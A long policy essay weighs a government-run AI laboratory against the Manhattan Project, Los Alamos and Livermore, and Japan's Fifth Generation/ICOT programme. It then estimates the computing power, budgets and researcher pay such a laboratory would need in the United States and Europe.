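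Franck and colleagues did not think secrecy would preserve an American monopoly, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They expected other countries to need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report also anticipated the argument that Congress and the public would demand a return on the money already spent. It replied that Americans would understand why a country might prepare a weapon only for an extreme emergency, as the United States had with poison gas. A government that had spent $100 billion on an AI model might face similar pressure to use it, although the spending would not make the model any safer.

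The report failed partly because it came too late. On 1 June 1945, ten days before it was finished, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody is certain that Stimson ever read it.

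But officials had considered a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence raised the idea at the committee's meeting on 31 May. Others replied that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the test area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of a surprise attack.

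The committee also had its own panel of scientific advisers: Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, officials created this panel partly to appease discontented scientists. In its 16 June report, the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite the country's leading physicists.

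Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) argued that the United States could not justify atomic attacks on Japan until it had at least published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Szilard and 69 others signed in Chicago, and 67 people signed at Oak Ridge.

Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves disliked Szilard and did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor President Harry Truman saw it before the bombing. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces a letter of 4 July in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about one of Szilard's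 past meetings.

If Truman had read the petition, he probably would have made the same decision, because his closest advisers and the Science Panel agreed on it. But the scientists could reach the president only through the people whose plans they were criticising, and secrecy law prevented them from appealing to the public. Scientists at a secret AI laboratory would therefore need a way to raise objections without going through its director.

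### The laboratories that stayed

Los Alamos stayed open after the war, although it could have closed. Many of its best-known scientists went back to universities, and the Manhattan Project as a whole lost more than 10,000 workers in September 1945 alone. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, took over the project's sites and kept the laboratory working on weapons.

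Six years later the government founded a competitor. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, thought the laboratory was too slow and unenthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. He and Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because it would split a limited supply of experts. But the Air Force was interested in sponsoring one itself, and the commission gave in. The new laboratory opened at Livermore in California in September 1952, also under the University of California.

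Events quickly undermined Teller's complaint. In November, Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device. Livermore's first test, the following March, was so weak that part of the tower holding the device survived. Livermore later did better, above all with a warhead small enough for submarine missiles, and the two laboratories began to check each other's work. These checks have been especially valuable since 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing and had to rely on calculations and expert judgement.

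A second state laboratory for AI could offer the same benefit, because scientists who had not built a model would be more willing to find fault with it. It might also create competition within the government. Livermore had to justify its existence, and the obvious way to do so was to design new weapons.

The laboratories' directors also gave advice on policies that affected the laboratories' own future. In 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, urged President Jimmy Carter not to ban all nuclear tests, because they thought the country needed tests to be sure its weapons worked. Agnew later took credit for changing Carter's mind. But other weapons experts, including Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, told Carter that the country could manage without tests.

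Agnew and Batzel may have been sincere, and companies have at least as much reason to defend their work. But a president would naturally ask a state AI laboratory whether to pause capability research, and the laboratory's staff would have a great deal to lose from a pause.

The national laboratories have also expanded well beyond weapons, into fields from particle physics to batteries. A Los Alamos speaker recorded by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History argues that the laboratory does its security work better because it is free to explore other subjects. That is plausible, but the argument also helps the laboratory justify its budget. A government that wanted a temporary AI project would probably have to write the closing date into law, and even then a later Congress could extend it.

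### Is AI enough like the bomb?

Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, on subjects from early development to safety regulation. It concludes that a historical comparison can inform policy even when the technologies are very different. This seems right, if writers specify which feature of the history they are comparing.

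In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear analogy is leading AI policy in the wrong direction, although she finds one part of it helpful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a dangerous model. But a missile does its damage directly, within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats.

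A state laboratory would partly address her concern by taking the decision to release a model away from a chief executive. But if the president decided alone, one person would still hold that power.

Other critics emphasise ownership. A commentary in the South China Morning Post says that the government seized the land, set the agenda and controlled the patents for the Manhattan Project, while the Genesis Mission has to ask companies for access to their data. This is mostly right, although universities and companies employed many of the wartime scientists. DuPont, which built Hanford, also agreed to a profit of one dollar, which is very different from any terms an AI company would accept today.

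The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks that finance distinguishes the AI boom from the Manhattan Project. Speculative money drives the boom, and he repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A publicly funded laboratory would remove some of the pressure to keep going, but not all of it. The Manhattan Project had no investors to satisfy, and it still continued after the German threat had gone.

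In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, argues that the national laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, have much to offer AI. He accepts that the analogy with the project itself "breaks down rather quickly", because companies own most of the talent and ideas in AI. But the laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, long experience of guarding secrets, and expertise in nuclear power, which could supply data centres. They can also help competing firms without leaking one firm's secrets to another, as Idaho National Laboratory does for companies designing new reactors.

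This is a good case for using the laboratories to test models or host sensitive research, but a weaker one for having them build frontier models. Poneman himself notes that the department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned to release new AI chips every year. He also describes its 95,000 contractors as working under some 14,000 federal officials "at least theoretically", which suggests that federal oversight may be weak and raises some concern about giving the contractors more responsibility.

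The most damaging difference, I would have thought by any measure, is the goal.

The Manhattan Project could show that its bomb worked with a single test, which it carried out in July 1945. Nobody has a comparable test for AGI, and researchers would keep improving a model after it passed any test they chose. The government was also the project's only customer, so the bomb did not have to compete on price.

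Chessen and Martell make a related objection, that the Manhattan Project was a secret effort with a single use, whereas AI has many uses and needs public trust. They would rather imitate the Apollo programme, which was civilian and open. Apollo's openness would address the secrecy, but Apollo had the same two advantages as the bomb project, a single clear goal and the government as the only buyer.

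The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with the energy research that the United States began after the 1973 oil crisis. The energy programme sought clean, cheap and reliable energy at the same time, and private customers had to want the results. By 2008 the government had spent $118 billion on it, compared with $22 billion on the Manhattan Project and $98 billion on Apollo (all in 2008 prices). Most observers thought the energy programme had achieved less than the other two.

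The Manhattan Project might be a reasonable guide for a laboratory that built one secure model to defend government networks, because such a laboratory would have a fairly clear goal and a guaranteed customer. A laboratory for general-purpose AI that had to sell its models, serve scientists and catch up with private companies would be more like the energy programme. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, one of that programme's best-known ventures, backed large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration lost interest.

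## What happened when Japan set up a state institute for AI in 1982?

Japan set up a public institute for AI, whereas CERN and Los Alamos worked on physics. In October 1981, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS), a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in 1982 to lead the work.

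MITI wanted to strengthen Japan's computer industry. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a critical account, adds that foreigners had accused Japan of copying the United States, and that MITI hoped ICOT would show that Japan could innovate. This probably added to the appeal of an approach that American companies were not using.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The staff figure seems to cover only the institute, ICOT. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) counts 90 people at ICOT in the 1991 financial year and another 500 at companies working for it under contract.

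ICOT could not choose most of its researchers, who were on loan from eight large Japanese firms. They usually stayed about three years, then returned to their employers, who sent younger replacements. The research leaders mostly stayed throughout.

ICOT was therefore only partly a state laboratory. The government paid for the project and set its goals, but the companies employed most of the researchers. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe call these companies its "member-owners" in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993).

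### A bet on logic

ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future computing. ICOT planned to achieve this through logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. In a logic program, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. A tiny program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, might contain these four lines (here in English):

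- Ben is a parent of Chika.
- Dai is a parent of Chika.
- Aiko is a parent of Dai.
- If Y is a parent of Z, and X is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Z.

The programmer does not have to describe the search. When someone asks for a grandparent of Chika, the computer looks for a parent of Chika and finds Ben. It finds no parent for Ben, so it goes back and tries Chika's other parent, Dai. Dai's parent is Aiko, so it answers "Aiko".

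ICOT wanted to do this with far more knowledge. One of its later programs, Helic-II, combined rules from the penal code with past cases to predict the judgments a court might reach. Searching that much material takes a long time, so ICOT designed machines with hundreds of processors working at once. In the small example, one processor could check Ben's family while another checked Dai's.

This was hard in practice, because the processors had to keep track of one another's unfinished guesses. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the project moved from Prolog to languages with "committed choice", in which the computer runs only the first rule whose opening test succeeds and discards the alternatives. Such a program might choose Ben and never find Aiko, unless the programmer had written the search by hand.

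In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the computer scientist David Warren thought this change took ICOT away from its original vision. Its new language, KL1, had no built-in search for solutions, and programmers had to specify which work the machine should do in parallel. Warren was not a neutral judge, because his group in Bristol had developed a competing language, but he was right that programmers lost much of the convenience that had made logic programming attractive.

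### Ordinary chips caught up

ICOT did meet its main speed target, which was set in logical inferences per second. One inference is roughly one step in a search like the one for Chika's grandparent. When the project began, the best Prolog systems performed about 40,000 inferences a second. ICOT aimed for 100 million, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that it reached 150 million.

But ICOT had spent much of its effort on special hardware, while companies were improving ordinary chips for a far bigger market. Roland and Shiman (2002) note in *Strategic Computing* that competition over personal computers eventually funded far more research than a $1 billion American government programme of the period did. Warren pointed out that by 1992 good commercial processors already matched or beat ICOT's earlier single-processor machines.

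ICOT then rewrote KL1 to run on ordinary computers. Uchida reports that it reached 3.7 million inferences a second on a machine from the American company DEC. In theory, about forty of those machines would have matched ICOT's 150 million, although communicating with each other would have slowed them somewhat.

Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT had only demonstrated its applications and that nobody used them regularly. The project therefore lacked the strong customer demand that might still have made special hardware worthwhile. Japanese computer manufacturers became disenchanted, partly because the project relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. A committee set up by MITI thought highly of the research but concluded that companies could not turn it into products within a few years.

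ICOT's approach also required people to write down what the computer should know. For one project, biologists drew up hundreds of diagrams of chemical reactions, which then had to go into the database in a formal language. Today's general-purpose models learn from huge amounts of text instead. Nobody could have trained such a model on the chips of the 1980s, so ICOT did not overlook an obvious alternative. But it would have had trouble adopting a different approach, because its machines, languages and training all depended on logic programming.

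According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the work had three stages, and the plans and budget for each were to depend on the results of the previous one. Warren still thought the programme was too rigid because it had a fixed length, milestones and machines to deliver, as if it were developing a product. These accounts can both be true, since ICOT could revise its plans at each stage without questioning the approach that all the stages shared.

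The French computer scientist Gilles Kahn (1992) wrote in *FGCS Assessment* that a common purpose had given everyone at ICOT a way to measure progress. But he thought it could also lead researchers to pass over an important problem because it didn't fit the direction of their project.

A state laboratory for general-purpose AI could get stuck in the same way, especially if its government chose an unusual approach to stand out from American companies. BIGAI in Beijing is making a somewhat similar bet today. Running several research programmes side by side, as Juijn and colleagues propose, would reduce the risk if the laboratory's leaders were willing to close the ones that failed. ICOT is only one example, and companies also get stuck on bad ideas. But a country that puts most of its researchers into one institute has fewer people left to try other approaches.

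### What ICOT left behind

The foreign scientists who assessed ICOT in 1992 judged it more favorably than the press did. Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that its scientific success was "not to be disputed". ICOT's theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, settled some open problems in algebra.

Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT for a year, thought its most underrated result was a generation of trained people (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). Tick saw engineers from rival companies cooperating, which was unusual in Japan at the time. They also worked with universities, published their results and exchanged email with foreign colleagues. An unusually large number earned PhDs, and several left their employers in a country where people often stayed with one company for life. Uchida counted about 30 researchers from ICOT and its partner companies who moved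 to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

ICOT also gave away its software, starting with 77 programs in 1992. Many of the large programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. The main purpose of a two-year follow-on project was to make them run on other computers. By the end of 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files.

These assessments are probably a little generous. ICOT had invited outsiders to review its work, and several came from the same small field. Gallaire had run a similar European laboratory and admitted having much in common with the project. Tick conceded that the companies could presumably have learned to design processors by building something more conventional, and the same may be true of much of the other training.

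Unlike Los Alamos, ICOT closed in March 1995, about three years later than first planned. The government had already cut its budget from ¥7.2 billion in the 1991 financial year to ¥1.3 billion two years later. Warren had wanted a smaller, more flexible successor, while Tick had wanted a permanent national institute. Borrowed staff had hindered long-term research, but they probably made ICOT easier to close, because most of them had jobs to go back to.

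### The answers from abroad

Other countries reacted long before anyone could know whether ICOT would succeed. The ICL Technical Journal (1987), published by a British computer company, called Japan's 1981 announcement "the trigger" for a rush of programmes in the United States and Europe.

Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo that October and then asked a committee under John Alvey to propose a response. The government launched the Alvey Programme in April 1983. Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, gives the estimated cost as £350 million over five years. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of some industrial projects' costs, but ministers would pay only half, because they feared that research that cost companies almost nothing would drift away from industry's needs. Hansard (1985) reports that the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects by July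 1985. Alvey therefore spread its money much more widely than ICOT did.

In the United States, computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research centre, in January 1983. Later that year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage battles. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, which paid for joint projects between companies and researchers in different countries.

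| Programme | Money | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | ¥54 billion (about $417 million), 1982–92 | ICOT and Japanese companies |
| Strategic Computing | An extra $1 billion, 1983–93 | Universities and companies paid by DARPA |
| MCC | A budget of nearly $70 million by 1985 | A centre owned by 21 companies |
| Alvey | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government | Companies and universities |
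| ESPRIT, first phase | About 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half from the Community | Companies and universities |

*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) argues that Japan's announcement started a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. It was an unusual arms race because ICOT had no military purpose, welcomed foreign researchers and eventually gave its software away.

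### Fear of Japan, or an excuse?

The American case has the best evidence, because Roland and Shiman interviewed many of the people involved. They show that DARPA wanted more money for computing before Japan announced anything. The head of its computing office had taken the job in 1979 on condition that the budget would grow. He thought cuts in the 1970s had left university research short of money, and that chips, parallel computers and AI were close to major advances. Japan's plan gave him another reason to spend more. His first written proposal, in September 1982, asked for roughly $650–730 million over six years and justified the request by citing competition with Japan.

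Japan's project alarmed Congress more than it did DARPA. In 1983 Feigenbaum, who evaluated ICOT ten years later, published a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck in which they warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, and he repeated the warning to a congressional committee. That April a senior congressional aide, Anthony Battista, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista thought he should spend substantially more.

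Cooper and some of his colleagues had been to Japan to see the project, and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper presented Japan as a threat anyway, and later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". In its official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA used a different justification, opening with "critical problems in defense".

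Fear of Japan therefore probably helped DARPA get the money for Strategic Computing sooner and with fewer questions, but it did not create the programme. President Reagan's military build-up also helped with the funding. ESPRIT had earlier origins too, because European officials had begun talks with the large electronics companies before the Japanese announcement. Alvey and MCC look more like responses to Japan, and Warren lists both among the programmes that the perceived threat stimulated. Even for them, ICOT was only part of the reason, because Japanese companies were already beating Western ones in cars, televisions and memory chips, which made a new plan from MITI easy to believe.

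Strategic Computing did not produce intelligent machines either. Its managers dropped the weakest parts and continued the strongest under the name "high performance computing". They could do this more easily than ICOT because they had funded many kinds of research from the start.

A government that announced a state laboratory for AGI today might provoke a similar response. Foreign officials would have to judge it by its stated goals because it would have no results yet, and some of them would have unfunded plans of their own. Openness might not reassure them much, since Cooper was able to inspect the Japanese project and decided that it was no threat, but still told Congress that it was.

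## Could a state laboratory get enough computing power and researchers?

ICOT lost ground partly because companies improved ordinary chips faster than it could improve specialized ones. A state laboratory for general-purpose AI could buy the same chips as everybody else, but it would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world for both the chips and the people who know how to use them. The United States could probably get enough of both if it were willing to take them from its own companies. European governments could pay for a serious laboratory but would struggle to keep it from falling behind the leaders.

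### An American project on the scale of Apollo

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power an American national project could gather by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government would pool the private sector's AI hardware and spend as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. It neither predicts nor recommends such a project, and does not consider the politics.

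Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of US national output, and on Apollo at 0.8 per cent. In 2025 those shares would have been about $122 billion and $244 billion. One calculation assumes that a project spends the larger amount each year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware.

They then estimated that this money would buy a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, provided about 22 billion operations a second per dollar, and they expected this figure to rise by 30 per cent a year. They assumed the project would use all its chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, with less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed.

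As a check, Berg and Ho instead projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which suggested that the country would have about 27 million "H100 equivalents", a unit that measures the computing power of different chips in terms of Nvidia's H100. They estimated that this could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, although the assumptions of their first calculation give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or one 400th of the headline figure.

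The two-year acceleration is measured against the normal trend. The largest training runs have been growing at least fourfold each year. At that rate, it would take about four and a half years, until the middle of 2029, to get from Grok 3, the biggest model when Berg and Ho wrote, to 2 × 10²⁹ operations. A project that got there by the end of 2027 would be almost two years early.

Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before electricity did. They calculated that the project's chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Power stations of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim this power for the project under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets it put its own orders first.

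### How the estimate looks in 2026

Company spending has overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho considered extraordinary. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, which amounts to an Apollo-sized annual budget about every four months. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated the big American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at $670 billion for the year, or about 2 per cent of national output, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Some of the companies' capital spending has little to do with AI, since only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division, but the gap is too large for this to change the comparison much.

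The chips have also arrived early. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held through 2026, the total would reach about 50 million, and American companies would own well over 27 million of them.

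So instead of raising money for new chips, a national project would need to obtain chips that companies already use to earn revenue, which is probably harder. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A project that took all the companies' chips for 100 days would have to shut down ChatGPT and much of the cloud computing that other businesses rent.

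A milder version would merge only the leading developers. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. At the trend of fourfold growth a year, a 3.5-fold jump equals about eleven months of growth. Berg and Ho similarly say that pooling existing resources alone would probably bring scaling forward by about a year. A two-year gain therefore looks attainable only if the government takes nearly every AI chip in the country. One year is a better guess for a merger of the leading companies, and assumes they could combine chips of different makes, in different states,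 into one working system.

Berg and Ho's electricity estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes an xAI data centre in Memphis that had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, cost $35.8 billion and used 946 megawatts. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 23 GW, three times the estimate. Berg and Ho assume 40 per cent utilisation, which may explain the difference, because a chip that completes 40 per cent of its theoretical arithmetic still draws most of its full power. Chips delivered in 2027 will be more efficient, but probably not three times as efficient.

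No single site is close to either figure. The biggest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is a campus of just over 1 GW in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. A project could train one model across many sites, which would make the power easier to find but the engineering harder. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the most difficult case for electricity.

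Their cost figure is much more plausible. At Colossus 2's price, 27 million H100 equivalents would cost about $870 billion, somewhat more than the $732 billion that an Apollo-sized budget would provide over three years.

Berg and Ho also mention two problems that money cannot easily fix. The crisis that prompts a national project might be a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of new chips. And before training a much larger model, engineers have to train a series of smaller ones, one after another, to find out what breaks. A government that suddenly had 400 times as much computing power as the last run used could therefore not safely use it all at once.

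### What European money would buy

The sums that European governments have discussed are a good deal smaller. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the follow-up to the plan by Juijn and colleagues, puts the cost of a European institute at €30–35 billion over its first three years. As for the companies, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Microsoft made capital investments of $45.2 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent company, $51.4 billion. Alphabet therefore spent about $560 million a day. With a euro worth about $1.17 and a pound about $1.33, its spending compares with the public budgets as follows:

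| Public budget | In dollars | Time Alphabet took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's SOFAIR and BOLD, up to £60 million over six years | $80 million | About three and a half hours |
| EFAI's initial funding, just over €1 billion | $1.2 billion | 2 days |
| Public money for the EU's gigafactories, up to €10 billion | $11.7 billion | 3 weeks |
| The proposed European institute, €30–35 billion over three years | $35–41 billion | 9 to 10 weeks |

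The institute would be by far the most expensive AI project any European government has considered, but its three-year budget would pay for roughly one data centre like xAI's Colossus 2.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the public projects, because Alphabet also builds data centres for its advertising business and cloud customers. Anthropic is a better match for a laboratory. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI. Judging from figures Epoch AI took from press reports, about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 went on developing models and the rest on running them for customers. If that split still holds, Anthropic is now spending about $24 billion a year on developing models. The European institute would have about $10.5 billion a year left after paying its staff, a little under half as much.

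That is a respectable budget. A public laboratory without millions of paying customers to serve could use nearly all its chips for research, and half of Anthropic's research computing would have been enough for a frontier model not long ago. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold each year. After one more such year, the institute would have about a ninth as much as Anthropic. To keep up, its funding would need to grow faster than any parliament has ever approved for science.

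Growth in computing power may slow, though. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, and that they will be unable to keep increasing their share within a few years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, from around $1 trillion. If growth slows for this reason, a laboratory with a large, steady budget would fall behind more gradually, and a government that had waited might get more for its money.

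The hardware in the original plan would also have been competitive when Juijn and colleagues proposed it. Each of its 200,000 "superchips" joins two processors and does roughly the work of four or five H100s, so the total equals about 0.9 million H100s. That is slightly less than Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2025. The EU limits its investment in each "AI factory", as it calls its existing shared computing centres, to €400 million. The Centre for Future Generations calculates that this would buy about 5,000 of the same chips.

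Europe would also need data centres with enough power to run the chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 0.9 million H100 equivalents need about 0.8 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all the AI data centres in Europe will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026, so this one laboratory would need two-fifths as much power as all of them combined.

Factories are already making AI chips at close to full capacity, as Europe 2031 notes, so a new buyer mostly takes chips that someone else would have had. A government could rent instead, but rents have risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, and the $15 billion a year that Anthropic has agreed to pay for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is more than the European institute's entire budget would be. The United States could get chips ahead of other buyers with a priority order like the one its congressional commission recommended, but a European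 government has no such power over an American manufacturer.

### Who owns the computing power

Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to a few American companies. In the spring of 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of it, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to Abecassis and colleagues. The American and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 large machines. The survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power it was meant to count, but its country totals roughly agreed with other data.

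More recent estimates still put Europe's share at about 5 per cent. China's share depends on the measure. Europe 2031 gives China about 11 per cent of the electrical capacity but only about 5 per cent of the computing power, because Chinese chips do less work per unit of electricity. The 5 per cent figure may be too low, because Europe 2031 relies on Epoch AI's ownership figures, which leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Counting those would put China closer to 10 per cent of the world total.

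Ownership has also shifted from public to private. In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the computing power in the survey, and companies less than 40 per cent. By 2025 companies owned about 80 per cent and public bodies about 15 per cent, with the rest in mixed ownership. The true public share is probably lower, because companies announce their machines less often than governments do. The fastest public machine, El Capitan at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of the fastest private one. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

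A government could still rent private machines, as most AI companies do, but it would often be renting from a competitor, and nearly always from a company under American law. Japan's new Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's latest chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the project will therefore remain exposed to American decisions, even if its data and models are Japanese. Brookings also says Washington might attach conditions to chip sales if a group of allies tried to build an alternative.

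### What researchers earn

Even with enough chips, a state laboratory would need people who can keep a large training run going, and companies pay them extremely well. The Federation of American Scientists' comparison with the federal pay cap, about $200,000, implies that new PhDs at AI companies often earn $400,000 a year and senior researchers $1 million or more. The best-known researchers earn far more. When Meta rebuilt its AI laboratory in 2025, press reports put a few of its offers above $100 million.

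The European plan is more generous than a civil-service pay scale. Juijn and colleagues set aside €4.5 billion over three years for about 3,000 staff, or €500,000 per person per year, including pensions and other costs. That budget could match an ordinary researcher's pay in California and leave some money for a few star researchers, particularly if many of the staff were technicians and administrators. Leicht would spend $65 billion on staff over four years, which would be more than $5 million per person per year for a staff of the same size.

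Ministers would have to defend these salaries to voters, who might object to a public employee earning several times as much as the prime minister. Unlike a public laboratory, companies can also pay partly in shares, which have made many early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic rich.

But some good researchers will accept much lower pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test AI models for dangerous abilities, has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly half of what a new PhD might earn at an American company. It has still hired more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, is an Oxford professor who also worked at DeepMind.

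The institute could offer researchers the chance to test important models before release, advise ministers directly, and work on safety without a product deadline. Its London location also helped, because DeepMind has trained many researchers there who may not want to move to California.

A state laboratory that built frontier models might not have the same appeal, because someone who takes a pay cut to check companies' models for dangers might refuse to help build a more powerful one. The institute also needs few people who have run enormous training jobs, the people companies pay most to keep. It is therefore good evidence that a government can staff a testing laboratory, or the safety department of a larger one, but weaker evidence that a government can staff the rest of the larger laboratory.

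Researchers also have to believe that a public job will last. In December 2025 the US Congress held a hearing on the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the Trump administration had ended billions of dollars' worth of grants, "fired world-class scientists" and proposed a 7 per cent cut to the department's Office of Science. Ross is a political opponent of the administration, but scientists were worried too. In a March 2025 poll of readers by the journal *Nature*, three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who answered said they were considering leaving the United States. Readers who were angry about the cuts were more likely to answer, so the true share was surely lower.

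AI fared well in the same budget. In the week of the hearing, the department announced the $320 million for AI in science, most of it for the national laboratories. A researcher might reasonably conclude that a state AI laboratory would be safe while AI remained a government priority. But the next administration might have other priorities, and the people the laboratory most needs would not have to take that risk, because they could always get another job.

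### Passports and clearances

AI research depends heavily on people who have moved between countries. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, about 42 per cent worked outside the country where they took their first degree, down from 55 per cent three years earlier. Among those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Where people took their first degree is a rough guide to birthplace and an even rougher one to citizenship, but it is the best measure available across many countries.

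A laboratory that did classified work would lose many of these people. American rules allow only citizens to hold a security clearance, with narrow exceptions, and an investigation can take most of a year. If half of the researchers in MacroPolo's American group who studied abroad have since become citizens, the citizenship rule would still exclude about three in ten of the whole group. Some naturalised citizens might also fail the investigation, or decline it, because they have parents or close friends in China.

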